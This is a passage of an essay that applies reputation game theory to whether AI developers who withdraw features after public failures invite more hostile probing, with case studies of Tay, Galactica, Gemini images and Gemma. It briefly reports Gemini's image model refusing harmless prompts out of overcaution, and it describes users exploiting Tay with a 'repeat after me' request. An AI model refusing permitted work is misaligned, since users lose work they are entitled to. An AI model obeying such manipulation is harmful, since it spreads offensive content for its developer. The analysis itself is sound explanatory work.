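Kreps and Wilson mostly assume that a is greater than 1, which means a weak developer gains more from being spared one prober than it loses by holding firm once. They also assume that b is between 0 and 1, so a prober gains if the developer retreats and loses if the developer holds firm.

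The value of b follows from the inequality that decides whether a person probes at all. Producing one failure takes 1/s sessions on average and so costs c/s, from which the prober can subtract the private gain g. Call the remainder k = c/s − g. The prober pays k whatever the developer does, and receives v only if it retreats. If we measure everything in units of v, a retreat leaves the prober with 1 − k/v and a hold leaves them with −k/v, so

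b = 1 − k/v

The campaigner in the earlier example had c/s = 5, g = 1 and v = 10, so k = 4 and b = 0.6. A prober with b close to 1 has very little to lose.

### How a prober learns from a response

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. A strong developer always holds firm. If a weak one would hold firm with probability q, then after seeing the developer hold firm, observers revise its reputation from p to

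p / (p + (1 − p)q)

The denominator is the total chance that a developer of either kind holds firm. If q = 1, the formula gives p again, because people learn nothing from a response they expected from both kinds. The less likely a weak developer was to hold firm, the more its reputation rises when it does.

We can work backwards again, starting with the case where one prober is left. A weak developer then has no reason to hold firm, so the chance of a hold is p. The prober's average payoff is b − p, so they probe if p is below b.

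With two probers left and p below b, a weak developer must use a mixed strategy, holding firm with some probability between 0 and 1. If observers expected it to hold firm every time, a hold would leave its reputation unchanged and the last prober would probe anyway, so the developer would do better to retreat. If they expected it to retreat every time, a hold would convince them that it was strong and deter the last prober, so the developer would do better to hold firm. The probability of holding firm must therefore be the one at which a hold raises the developer's reputation to exactly b.

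The total chance of a hold is then p/b. Since a prober goes ahead only if that chance is below b, the first of these two probers goes ahead only if p is below b × b. Each additional prober adds another factor of b. With n probers left, counting the present one, that prober therefore stays away if

p > b^n

Because b is less than 1, b^n shrinks quickly as n grows, so when many probers are still to come, even a slight reputation for strength is enough to deter them. In Kreps and Wilson's example, b is 0.5 and the chance that the firm is strong is one in a thousand, yet challengers stay out as long as more than ten remain.

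A weak developer's response follows the same pattern. It holds firm for certain if p is at least b^(n−1), the level that matters to the next prober. Below that level, it holds firm with probability

(1 − b^(n−1))p / ((1 − p)b^(n−1))

Holding firm then raises the developer's reputation to exactly b^(n−1), where the next prober is indifferent and stays away with probability 1/a. The developer's average benefit is therefore a × 1/a = 1, which equals what it loses by holding firm, so it is willing either to hold or to retreat. Companies presumably don't choose at random during a scandal, but one can read the probabilities as describing how well outsiders can predict the result of an argument inside the company.

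### Twenty campaigners

Suppose there are 20 probers, all like the campaigner, with b = 0.6, and a developer with a reputation of 0.05. The first six powers of 0.6 are 0.6, 0.36, 0.216, 0.130, 0.078 and 0.047. Only the sixth is below 0.05, so these probers stay away while six or more of them remain. The first 15 therefore do nothing, and the developer doesn't have to prove anything to them.

The table shows what each prober faces. The rows from four probers onwards apply if every earlier prober, starting with the fifth-last, probed and the developer held firm each time.

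| Probers left | Reputation | Chance of retreat if probed | Campaigner's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 0.05 | 0 | −4 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.36 | −0.4 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |

A prober needs a 40% chance of retreat to break even. With six probers left the chance is only 36%, but with five left it is 61%, so the first of those five goes ahead. A weak developer then holds firm with probability (0.870 × 0.05)/(0.95 × 0.130), or about 0.35. If it does, its reputation rises from 0.05 to about 0.13, the level at which the next prober is indifferent between probing and not probing.

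The early probers stay away because even a weak developer would hold firm while many probers are still to come, to hide the fact that it is weak. The 5% chance of meeting a strong developer matters because it gives a weak one something to imitate. That chance would not deter the early probers by itself, because if only strong developers held firm, the chance of a retreat would be 95% and all 20 would probe.

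Kreps and Wilson note that the result is the same if one rival has all 20 opportunities to enter the market. A single pressure group that attacks every product a company launches should therefore behave like 20 separate campaigners, provided the company knows what the group wants and what it gives up by probing.

### What one retreat does to a reputation

A strong developer never retreats, so once a developer does, the probability that it is strong falls to zero by Bayes' rule. Everybody then knows that it is weak, as in Selten's original version of the game. Every later prober probes, and the developer retreats each time.

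This is why even a weak developer would hold firm early on. Suppose a = 2 and the first of the 20 campaigners probes by mistake. By retreating, the developer avoids losing 1, but the next 14 campaigners, who would have stayed away, all probe, and it loses 14 × 2 = 28. Kreps and Wilson write that "The power of reputation seems to be positively related to its fragility".

A developer that retreats also never recovers its reputation. If it held firm the next time, observers would ignore it, because Kreps and Wilson assume that nothing can change observers' belief that a developer is weak once they have formed it. They admit that this assumption is somewhat arbitrary. In the equilibrium, a developer known to be weak never holds firm again, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine what observers should conclude from an event with zero probability. They show that the equilibrium would also survive if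 holding firm restored the developer's reputation to b^(n−1), which would make the next prober indifferent between probing and not probing.

This model gives the claim that retreats invite hostile probing its strongest theoretical support. A prober who took it literally would conclude from the withdrawal of the Google Earth tool that Google would give way on its other products too. A less familiar implication of the model favours developers that already retreat often. Once a developer's reputation is zero, another retreat can't harm it further. On this account, the first retreat does the damage, and probers learn little more from a habit of retreating.

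The model's prediction depends heavily on how it defines a strong developer, though. Here, a strong developer never retreats from anything, so pulling a dangerous feature reveals as much weakness as pulling a rude one. Observers might instead suspect that a company is the kind that withdraws dangerous features and defends all the others. Pulling a dangerous feature would then be what they expected, so their suspicion would remain. Kreps and Wilson suspect that a theorist could get almost any result from such a game by choosing observers' initial doubt about the firm cleverly enough, and they say that game theory is no help in making that choice. Wolitzky gives the simple example of a small chance that the firm *always* gives way, which changes nothing in Kreps and Wilson's model because a weak firm gains nothing by imitating such a firm.

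### Milgrom and Roberts's version

Milgrom and Roberts published their model in the same journal issue. In their model, fighting for a single market is never profitable in itself, and challengers are unsure whether the firm is choosing at all. There is a small probability that it follows a fixed rule of fighting every challenger, and another that it always shares the market. A company might behave this way because it committed itself earlier, or because a committee makes its decisions without any consistent aim.

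Firms that do choose have different costs of fighting, which vary along a continuous scale, and each firm knows only its own. Challengers also differ in what else they could do with their money. With these differences, the model doesn't need mixed strategies. A firm fights if its cost is below a certain limit and shares if it is above, and the limit falls as fewer markets remain. When a firm fights, challengers learn that its cost is below the limit at that point. So a developer's reputation in this version is a record of the losses it has shown it will accept. The firm also discounts the future, valuing later profits less than immediate ones.

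The main conclusions are again that the firm fights early challengers, most challengers stay away, and a single failure to fight brings in every later one. Even a tiny chance that the firm follows the aggressive rule is enough. In one of Milgrom and Roberts' examples, every challenger has an alternative worth at least three quarters of what a shared market would bring. A firm that always fights then faces at most 4 challenges if that chance is about one in a thousand, 9 if it is one in a million and 14 if it is one in a billion, no matter how many markets it has.

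The possibility that the firm shares the market with every entrant encourages an early test. A challenger with little to lose enters to find out, and if the firm fights, its reputation jumps. For the same reason, a new AI company with no record might attract more probing at its first launch, and its first response would then be unusually informative. But new models attract probing anyway, so a burst of it would not show that anyone was testing the company's resolve.

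Milgrom and Roberts also show that a firm can deter a challenger who knows the firm is weak. In their example, a firm faces two challengers in turn. The firm and the first challenger both know that the firm would lose 0.2 by fighting and gain nothing directly, but the firm isn't sure whether the second challenger knows this. If the firm fights the first, there is an even chance that the second stays out, which would be worth 1 to the firm. Fighting therefore brings 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 on average, compared with nothing for sharing the market. The first challenger can see this and stays out. Similarly, a campaigner may be privately certain that a developer hates bad press and still expect it to refuse to back down, in order to deter people who are less certain.

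### Changing the inputs

A reputation deters the present prober only if enough others are waiting, and the number needed depends mainly on b. The table gives the smallest such number, counting the present prober, for two starting reputations.

| b | Chance of retreat needed to break even | Probers needed if p = 0.05 | Probers needed if p = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 2 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 6 | 11 |
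| 0.9 | 10% | 29 | 51 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 299 | 528 |

In most rows, the number needed less than doubles when the developer's initial reputation is cut to a tenth. Raising b from 0.6 to 0.99 multiplies that number by about 50. The number therefore depends much more on what a prober stands to lose than on how stubborn the developer looked at the start.

The first row describes the campaigner after better safeguards have halved s to 0.1. Producing a failure now takes effort c/s = 10, so k = 9 and b = 0.1, and a developer with a reputation of 0.05 needs to expect only two campaigners rather than six. Good safeguards and firmness therefore reinforce each other, because a prober who has to work harder to produce a failure loses more if the developer doesn't retreat.

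The last row describes a prober who hardly has to work. If the prober loses k = 0.1 from a failure and gains 10 from a withdrawal, b is 0.99, and even a 1% chance of retreat makes the attempt worthwhile. Van Ess's one-sentence requests to the Google Earth tool come close to this case. The firmness of a developer with such a product would deter the current prober only if at least about 299 similar probers were still to come. A large company may well face that many, but it would have to care about all of them, including those who might turn up years later.

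Firmness deters no prober whose private gain covers the whole cost of probing, as it does for the hobbyist and the journalist at s = 0.2. For them, k is zero or negative, so b is at least 1. The threshold is a power of b, so it is also at least 1, and a reputation cannot exceed it because a reputation is a probability. When safeguards halve s, however, the journalist's k becomes 10 − 8 = 2. With v = 3, b falls to a third, and a reputation of 0.05 is enough to deter the first journalist if three such journalists are expected.

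Real developers face a mix of hobbyists and campaigners, and holding firm against the hobbyists still does them some harm. Milgrom and Roberts allow for challengers who enter even when they are certain of a fight. For a very patient firm with a = 2 and a long future ahead, their condition implies that defending a reputation is worthwhile only if fewer than two thirds of challengers are like this. Hobbyists seem to be common among people who attack language models, so some developers may be above that limit. Those developers would suffer repeated losses to build a reputation with a small group of campaigners.

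Sometimes the developer can't tell whether a prober will attack no matter how it responds. In Kreps and Wilson's second model, one persistent challenger may or may not be the kind that enters regardless, so both sides have a reputation to protect. They play a game of chicken, each continuing at a loss in the hope that the other will give in first. A pressure group that has publicly promised to break every new release has a motive to keep its promise even when it expects the developer to hold firm.

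The developer's patience matters too. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a weak developer retreats at the first challenge if it values the next encounter at less than 1/(a + 1) of the present one, which is one third when a = 2. A company that expects to abandon a product line next month, or an executive who expects to leave, may value the next encounter less than that.

### When there is no last prober

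AI developers don't know who their last prober will be, so they can't use backward induction, which starts from the last encounter. Milgrom and Roberts show that in an endless series, a firm that values the future enough can credibly fight every challenger, even if everyone knows that fighting is costly. But always sharing the market is also an equilibrium, as are countless patterns in between, such as fighting all but every hundredth challenger. A record of firmness could therefore deter probers, but the theory no longer predicts that it will.

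Rasmussen adds that a game with an uncertain ending does not always behave like an endless one. It does if a product has the same small chance of closing every month, because its expected remaining life stays the same. If everyone knows that the product will close by a certain date, the remaining time shrinks and the end-of-game reasoning returns. An announced retirement date for a model should therefore encourage campaigners as it approaches, although they also have less to gain by then from forcing a withdrawal.

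Even in an endless series, a small doubt about what kind of developer probers face makes a prediction possible again. Wolitzky sets out a result by the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine that limits how often a consistently firm player can surprise people. If the developer always holds firm, probers will give a hold a probability below q at most log p / log q times, where p is the developer's starting reputation, the probability observers first give to its being a kind that never retreats. The campaigner probes only if the probability of a hold is below 0.6. With a starting reputation of 0.05, log 0.05 / log 0.6 is 5.9, so at most five campaigners would test this developer before the others gave up. The limit applies under many different beliefs about the other possible kinds of developer, as long as p is above zero.

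The argument so far assumes that probers learn about a developer only from how it responds to them. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026) adds outside news, after every encounter, about what kind of firm it is. For an AI company, this might be a leaked memo or an unguarded interview. The news tends to expose a weak firm over time, so the firm gains less by standing its ground. If the news is informative enough and the firm loses enough by standing its ground, complete deterrence never develops, however many encounters there are and however patient the firm is.

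## When a reputation for holding firm does not deter

In the chain-store models, a developer that keeps holding firm soon faces few probers. This requires that the developer care about later encounters and that probers see exactly how it responded to earlier ones. In the models, probers are also the only people watching, and every retreat is a sign of weakness. These conditions often don't hold for AI companies, which sometimes makes holding firm useless or a retreat harmless.

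### What a patient developer can secure

*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) gives a lower bound on the payoff that a long-lived player, such as a developer, can expect from a reputation. The player's *Stackelberg strategy* is the action it would most like to commit to. For a developer facing probers, this means holding firm every time. If probers think there is some chance, however small, that the developer always holds firm, its average payoff has a minimum that applies in every Nash equilibrium. The more patient the developer is, the closer this minimum comes to what it would earn if probers fully believed a promise to hold firm.

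With a starting reputation of 0.05, at most five campaigners test a developer that always holds firm. In the worst case they all come first. The developer loses 1 each time and then gains 2 from every later campaigner who stays away. If it values each encounter at 99% of the one before, its average payoff, with earlier encounters counting for more, is

−(1 − 0.99^5) + 2 × 0.99^5 ≈ 1.85

This is close to the 2 the developer would get if everyone believed its promise. At 90%, the average falls to 0.77. At 70%, it is −0.50, so the developer would do better to retreat every time and get 0.

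A developer also has to survive the testing. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) finds that when players' actions affect the chance that a game ends for good, fear of exit can remove even a very patient player's incentive to build a reputation. If each refusal to retreat carries a 20% chance that a regulator or parent company closes the product permanently, the developer gets through five campaigners only 33% of the time. Even with unlimited patience, its average payoff is therefore about 0.66 instead of 2, and it also risks losing whatever else the product earned.

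Levine and Fudenberg add that their result needs modifying when players move in turn, because different strategies can then look the same. For example, a prober who stays away never finds out whether the developer would have held firm. This doesn't harm the developer, which wanted the prober to stay away. It matters much more with customers, whom the developer wants to attract.

### When outsiders cannot tell what the developer did

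Outsiders can see whether a feature still works a week after a scandal, but they rarely see what the company decided. The feature may still be running because executives chose to defend it or because nobody has decided yet. If it is gone, the company may have given in, or engineers may have taken it down for repair.

Suppose a strong developer's feature is still running after a week 90% of the time and is otherwise down for repair. A weak developer intends to withdraw every feature but is slow, so its feature is still running after a week 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each feature still running after a week multiplies the odds that the developer is strong by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and each one that is down multiplies them by 0.1/0.4 = 0.25.

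A campaigner who expects a weak developer to withdraw the feature eventually, and who doesn't count a repair as a win, stays away once the developer's reputation reaches 0.6. Starting from 0.05, the reputation reaches that level after the feature survives nine times in a row. If outsiders could see the decision itself, once would be enough. But noise also makes a reputation harder to lose. After nine survivals the reputation is 0.67, and it falls to 0.34 if the feature then disappears once, whereas in Kreps and Wilson's model a single retreat reduces it to zero.

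This example fixes how each kind of developer behaves. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, instead let the long-lived player choose its actions in an endless game where outsiders get only a noisy signal of each one. They prove that if the player would not take the tough action in a single encounter, the noise eventually destroys its reputation, and outsiders are certain to learn that it is not the kind that always takes that action.

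A weak developer that has kept up a good reputation for years can give way a little with almost no harm to that reputation, because outsiders have seen so many incidents that one more ambiguous one hardly changes their minds. It has the same reason to give way next time, and many small concessions add up to a pattern that outsiders can detect. Always holding firm doesn't solve the problem, because it doesn't improve the developer's reputation if outsiders expect it from both kinds of developer.

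This result is compatible with the finding that a patient developer does well, because the two cover different periods. Theorists who find a benefit from patience take a starting reputation as given and ask how patient the developer has to be to benefit from it, counting from the first encounter. Cripps and colleagues take the developer's patience as given and look at the distant future, when the reputation has become too small to be worth defending. A developer can benefit from looking firm for years and still lose the reputation.

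They suggest that a reputation lasts only if something keeps renewing outsiders' doubt about what kind of player they face. At an AI company, a new chief executive or a takeover might do this, but it would also give campaigners a reason to test the company again.

The theorem has one gap when applied to hostile probing, because a developer that deterred everybody would have no incidents for outsiders to learn from. Hobbyists fill this gap by producing incidents that campaigners can study. A developer with many hobbyists among its users would probably find it harder to keep campaigners away for long.

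News can also arrive without any incident, as in Dilmé and Kolb's model, which limits how revealing it can be before deterrence fails. They measure this by how much, on average, the news after each encounter lowers the logarithm of the odds that a weak developer is strong. A sufficiently patient developer that expects enough encounters is sure to deter all the early campaigners if this average is at most

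(a / (a + x)) × (−ln b)

Here a is what the developer gains when a prober stays away, and x is what it loses by holding firm once. With a = 2, x = 1 and the campaigner's b of 0.6, the limit is 0.34, which corresponds to news that typically cuts the odds by 29%. If better safeguards reduce b to 0.1, the limit rises to 1.54, or a typical cut of 78%. A developer with a well-defended product can therefore keep its reputation through far more leaks and careless interviews. When deterrence fails in this model, nearly every prober in a very long series goes ahead against a weak developer.

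### Commitments that outsiders cannot see clearly

Milgrom and Roberts suggested that a firm might always fight because it had bound itself earlier. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, asked whether a sensible firm would choose to do so. In their model, there is a small chance that the firm can fix its response in every market in advance. Challengers then see the plan, with a very small chance of misreading it. The firm never commits to fighting and every challenger enters, as in Selten's paradox.

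The tiny error matters because it gives probers a reason to dismiss unexpected reports. If everyone expects a committed developer to have chosen a certain plan that holds firm against some probers, a prober who gets a report of a different plan will blame the error, so the reports have no influence.

Under the plan, there is a last prober against whom the developer holds firm. The developer will retreat from everyone after that, so an uncommitted developer gains nothing by holding firm here. Until now it has copied the plan because this kept later probers away, so the prober has learned nothing from its behaviour. The prober still sees only a small chance that the developer is committed, and probes. Holding firm would then be a pure loss, and the developer would have done better to leave it out of the plan. Once it does, an earlier prober becomes the last one, and the same argument applies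 until the plan never calls for holding firm.

I don't think

 this makes a record of firmness worthless. The result disappears if some developers are stubborn by temperament, since nobody then has to choose the commitment. Adolph and Wolfstetter also rule out plans that leave some responses to chance. They acknowledge that in a simpler game by the economist Kyle Bagwell, allowing such plans creates an equilibrium in which commitment keeps its value. Their argument applies best to a private resolution by a company's board that outsiders know only from rumours.

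People may also know what someone has promised without knowing how binding the promise is. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) studies borrowers who offer investors an interest rate and can later default. If they default, a court gives their assets to the investor. When investors can see the assets, a borrower with assets of 0.75 can credibly offer 50% and earns 0.25, while one with 0.24 can credibly offer only 20% and earns 0.16. When the assets are hidden, both earn 0.16, because the richer borrower can't prove that its promise is safer.

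By analogy, probers would give a developer no credit for being contractually forbidden to withdraw a feature unless they could see the contracts. However, Li's model is about lending, and its result depends on a particular rule for how investors interpret unexpected offers.

### Customers and regulators are watching too

Refusing to pull a feature may discourage campaigners but alarm others. A business customer whose logo appears beside a fake disaster wants the developer to act, and so may a regulator. Bar-Isaac and Deb (2013), in *(Good and Bad) Reputation for a Servant of Two Masters*, model someone who must maintain a reputation with two audiences that want opposite things, such as a manager who reports to both a finance director and a marketing director.

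The manager does two pieces of work in each period. Each director pays 1 for a piece done to their taste, m for a compromise and nothing for a piece done to the other's taste. Each manager finds one director's kind of work easy and can do it at no cost. The other kind costs C, and a compromise costs c. Suppose m = 0.8, c = 0.3 and C = 0.5, and the manager values the next period at 90% of this one. A manager with no reputation to think about does the easy work and earns 2.

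If both directors see everything, the manager can keep compromising on both pieces and earn 4 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.3 = 2.6. If each director sees only one piece, the manager can please one without the other finding out, and so does each piece the way the director who will see it prefers. Both directors expect this and pay only 1 each, so the manager earns 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and is worse off for caring about reputation than with no reputation at all.

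A developer would be addressing separate audiences if it defended a feature in public while privately assuring regulators that it would withdraw the next one. The public and the regulators would each have reason to be suspicious of what the developer had told the other. A response that everyone can see, such as narrowing the feature, at least makes a compromise possible.

In the model, a compromise lasts only if each audience values it at more than half of getting its own way. A similar condition applies to the campaigner, who values a failure at 1 and probes only if the expected prize is above 5. If the campaigner values a narrowing of the feature at 3, the prize is 4 even when the narrowing is certain, and the campaigner stays away. If the campaigner values it at 7, the prize is 8 and the campaigner probes. Blocking a few topics would therefore deter someone who wants the whole feature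 gone, but it might fully satisfy someone who objects only to those topics, and so encourage that person to probe.

The comparison is loose because campaigners don't pay the developer, although it benefits in a similar way when they stay away. Bar-Isaac and Deb also find that compromise disappears when the game lasts only two periods, even if both audiences see everything, so compromise may be hard to sustain for a product that is about to close. They suggest that someone with separate audiences may do better to serve only one and give up the income from the other.

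Alarmed customers also increase the developer's losses from holding firm. If their reaction raises the loss per refusal from 1 to 4, Dilmé and Kolb's limit on how revealing news can be falls from 0.34 to 0.17. The developer then has to hide its internal doubts much better to deter the same campaigners.

### Withdrawing sound features to look responsible

Concern for its reputation can also make a developer too cautious. In *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003), a player's wish to look good now eliminates everything that the player and its customers could have gained from each other. *When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2002) describes the car mechanic example behind this result.

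Each customer's car needs either a new engine or a tune-up, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. The right repair gives the customer and the mechanic a payoff of u each, and the wrong one gives each of them −w, where w is larger than u. Customers see which repairs earlier customers got, but not whether the cars needed them. If everyone knows that the mechanic wants to do the right repair, customers come and the mechanic is honest. Problems arise when there is a small chance that the mechanic is a bad one who replaces every engine.

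Suppose u = 1, w = 2 and the chance that the mechanic is bad starts at 5%. An honest mechanic replaces half the engines and a bad one replaces them all, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. Customers lose 0.5 on average with a bad mechanic and gain 1 with an honest one, so they stop coming once the chance that the mechanic is bad exceeds two thirds. That chance is 63% after five replacements in a row and 77% after six.

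Suppose an honest mechanic has just replaced five engines, and the next car also needs a new one. Replacing it would drive away all future customers. A tune-up would be the wrong repair, but it would prove that the mechanic isn't the bad kind, so a patient mechanic does the tune-up. A customer who expects a tune-up whatever is wrong with the car loses 0.5 on average, so customers stop coming after five replacements. That gives the mechanic the same reason to do the wrong repair after four. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, back to the first customer, so nobody ever comes. Since nobody learns anything about a mechanic without customers, the mechanic can't win them back.

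A developer could face the same temptation. After each viral failure, it learns privately whether the feature is sound or dangerous. Users gain if it keeps the sound features and withdraws the dangerous ones, but they suspect that some developers recklessly keep everything. A developer that has kept several sound features in a row therefore starts to look reckless. It can show that it isn't by withdrawing the next one, even if little is wrong with it. Users who expect this will hesitate to build their work around any of its features.

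In the chain-store models, a developer's five refusals to retreat give a campaigner reason to stay away. Here, they suggest that the developer badly needs to withdraw something, so this is a good time to probe.

Ely and colleagues find that the problem arises only when customers are free to stay away and anything the player does to attract them has some chance of looking like a bad player's behaviour. The problem can go away if customers think the player is likely enough to be committed to honesty. Ely and Välimäki show that the losses are also avoidable when everyone involved has long-run aims. Many business customers stay with an AI developer for years and can test its features themselves, so a complete loss of users seems unlikely. Occasional users who have already lost a feature they relied on have less reason to be patient.

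### What a retreat reveals

Whether a retreat encourages later probers depends on how they explain it. It may mean that the developer yields to pressure, or that the product was bad. Suppose one developer in five is *yielding* and withdraws any feature after a viral failure. The other four are *selective* and withdraw a feature only if it is bad, which is true of one feature in five. Before seeing any response, a campaigner expects a retreat with probability

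0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36

This is below the 0.4 the campaigner needs, so the campaigner stays away. Then the developer withdraws a feature that somebody else attacked. The table shows what the campaigner should now expect from the developer's next product, depending on what outsiders know about the withdrawn feature.

| What outsiders know about the withdrawn feature | Chance that the developer is yielding | Chance of a retreat next time |
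|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| It was bad | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| It was sound | 1 | 1 |

If the feature was clearly bad, both kinds of developer would have withdrawn it. Bayes' rule then gives 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.2, the same probability the campaigner started with. The campaigner learns nothing from the retreat about how the developer will treat its next product, and still stays away. An unexplained retreat raises the chance of another retreat to 0.64, which is enough to bring the campaigner in.

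With these numbers, the campaigner stays away if the evidence makes it at least 75% likely that the feature was bad. The developer's own word may not be enough, because a developer giving in to pressure would also say that the feature was bad. Evidence that others can check is more convincing. Van Ess's tests, for example, made it easy to believe that the Google Earth tool was faulty.

The example also assumes that faults in different products are independent, but AI developers often build several products on the same model. If a bad first feature raises the chance that the next one is bad from 0.2 to 0.4, the probability of a retreat next time is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52, and the campaigner probes even though the developer's reputation hasn't changed. Hobbyists would be interested too, since a product that shares the fault is easier to break. The developer could remove this reason to probe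 by repairing the shared model before the next launch, but not by responding more toughly to the first failure.

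## Features withdrawn after public failures, and what followed

If pulling features invites hostile probing, the history of AI products should include cases where someone makes a product fail, the developer visibly gives way, and other people then probe its later products because they expect it to give way again. The table compares six withdrawals on these points. It also includes OpenAI's removal of its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT, which users persuaded the company to reverse.

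| Product | Trigger | Hostile prompting | Time to withdrawal | Developer's explanation | Return | Later probing on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, Microsoft, March 2016 | Offensive tweets | Central | 16 hours | A "coordinated attack" | Brief and accidental; a successor in December | Reporters and users tested the successor |
| Galactica, Meta, November 2022 | False scientific text | Some, alongside ordinary questions | Three days | A pause after feedback | None for the public demo | None clearly linked |
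| Gemini pictures of people, Google, February 2024 | Historically inaccurate pictures | Some, alongside ordinary requests | Three weeks after launch, days after going viral | Two tuning faults | August 2024, with limits | Reporters tested a later version |
| Gemma in AI Studio, Google, October–November 2025 | A senator's letter | One leading question | Hours after the letter's publication | Non-developers were asking it factual questions | Stayed available through an API | The same question put to Gemini; similar questions from onlookers |
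| Instagram image feature, Meta, July 2026 | Objections about consent | Little or none | Three days | It "missed the mark" | None promised | None |
| Google Earth image tool, July 2026 | Fakes and experts' alarm | Central | One day | Screenshots that seemed to break its policies | Promised after repairs | None since the withdrawal |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, OpenAI, August 2025 | Launch of GPT-5 | None | Planned removal | A newer model replaced it | Within days, for paying users | None linked to the reversal |

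### Tay, Galactica and Gemini's pictures

Tay comes closest to a pure case of hostile probing. Microsoft built the chatbot to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24 and released it on Twitter. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft suspended it within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets. PCWorld reported a common belief that users had exploited the request "repeat after me". Tay would repeat whatever followed, and seemed to add it to its vocabulary. Users could therefore make a Microsoft account post an offensive tweet by sending one short message.

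In an apology that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Microsoft said it had tried to prevent abuse with filters, user studies and stress tests, and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" that had exploited a vulnerability. This may have been accurate, but Microsoft was also telling onlookers that a small group had got a large company's product withdrawn in less than a day.

It's doubtful that most of the attackers wanted Microsoft to withdraw Tay. When people suspected that Microsoft staff were editing Tay's tweets, some protested under the hashtag "#JusticeForTay", which suggests that part of the audience preferred Tay as it was. In the earlier model's terms, the private gain g for these people was high, the effort c was close to zero and the value of a withdrawal, v, may well have been negative. They would have attacked Tay whatever they expected Microsoft to do.

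Microsoft promised to bring Tay back once it had fixed the vulnerability. The bot returned by accident about a week later, posted more embarrassing tweets and went offline for good. In December 2016 Microsoft launched a successor, Zo, which steered away from politics and religion. BuzzFeed News reported in July 2017 that Zo had called the Quran "very violent" in reply to a question about health care. Microsoft said it had dealt with the fault, and it kept Zo running until 2019.

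Zo's history fits poorly with the simplest chain-store model, in which a developer that has retreated once always retreats again. Microsoft withdrew Tay, but one bad answer did not lead it to withdraw Zo. The testing of Zo is also weak evidence that people expected another retreat, because the successor to such a notorious chatbot would have attracted reporters even if Microsoft had left Tay online.

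Meta trained its Galactica language model on 48 million scientific papers and other reference works, and opened a public demo that could summarise research and write encyclopedia articles. Users soon posted examples of the confident nonsense it generated, including an article about the history of bears in space. Meta took the demo down after three days. Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, complained on Twitter that people could no longer "have some fun by casually misusing it".

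Critics replied that ordinary use had exposed the faults. Meta intended Galactica for scientists looking up information. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, had asked it about subjects he knew well and found the answers wrong or biased, though they sounded authoritative.

A tougher reputation might have kept some of the mockers away if LeCun was right, but if Black was right, the same faults would have surfaced anyway, a little later and with less mockery. Some people prompted the model to mock it and others to test it seriously. The critics had the better case, because Black's experience would have been enough to discredit a research tool, and Meta's own website warned that the model could make things up. LeCun's complaint probably encouraged mockers more than the withdrawal did, since he told them publicly that they had succeeded.

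The demo never returned, although researchers could still download the model. No later wave of probing against Meta clearly goes back to it.

Google's Gemini app had been making pictures of people for about three weeks when the results became a scandal. Users who asked for German soldiers of 1943 or America's founding fathers got people of various ethnicities. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reported that the pictures went viral and that Google paused the feature that Thursday. Some of the requests were ordinary, so normal use would have uncovered the failure. Once word spread, people who saw political bias in the pictures made the failure more visible by asking for popes and Vikings to collect more examples.

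In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, described two faults in the feature. Google had tuned it to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense, and the model had grown so cautious that it refused harmless prompts. Raghavan also explained that Google had wanted to avoid the problems of earlier image generators, such as violent or sexual pictures. The effort to prevent one kind of public failure therefore seems to have helped cause another, without anybody probing harder.

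An admission like this should give a campaigner little reason to expect another withdrawal, because the stated reason was a bad product, which anyone could check against the pictures. But Raghavan ended by saying that Gemini might still produce embarrassing results and that Google would "continue to take action whenever we identify an issue", which could mean anything from adding a filter to withdrawing the feature again.

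Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also promised internal changes, including "improved launch processes" and "robust evals and red-teaming" (Michigan Public, 2024). Six months after the pause, Google announced in *New in Gemini* that pictures of people would return with a new image model, starting in English with paying consumers and business customers. Google excluded photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, any pictures of minors, and scenes with excessive gore, violence or sex.

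These terms make it hard to learn anything from how much people probed the restored feature. The exclusions reduce s, the chance of finding a failure worth posting. Limiting access to subscribers leaves fewer possible probers, each with a paid account to lose. Any of these changes could explain a fall in probing after the relaunch, while a rise could be explained by people having something new to try.

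The clearest record of later testing comes from November 2025, well over a year after the feature returned. In *Google’s Nano Banana Pro generates excellent conspiracy fuel*, Ricker (2025) described getting Gemini's newest image generator, without special tricks, to depict a second gunman at the scene of President Kennedy's assassination, the White House on fire and Mickey Mouse flying a plane into the Twin Towers.

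The reporters chose conspiracy theories and disasters, perhaps because Google had fixed the fault that caused the last withdrawal. Probers who wanted another withdrawal might have looked for that kind of failure again. Google kept the generator available, yet eight months later people were using the Google Earth tool to make pictures of the US Capitol flooded, much like the earlier picture of the White House burning. This kind of failure recurred even though it had not led to a withdrawal, presumably because such pictures are easy to make and alarming to look at.

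### Gemma and the senator

Gemma's removal is the best evidence that giving way leads to further demands. At a Senate hearing on 29 October 2025, Senator Blackburn confronted a Google vice president, Markham Erickson, with a story Gemma had invented, in which the conservative activist Robby Starbuck was accused of child rape and she defended him. Erickson replied that such "hallucinations" were a known problem and that Google was working hard to reduce them.

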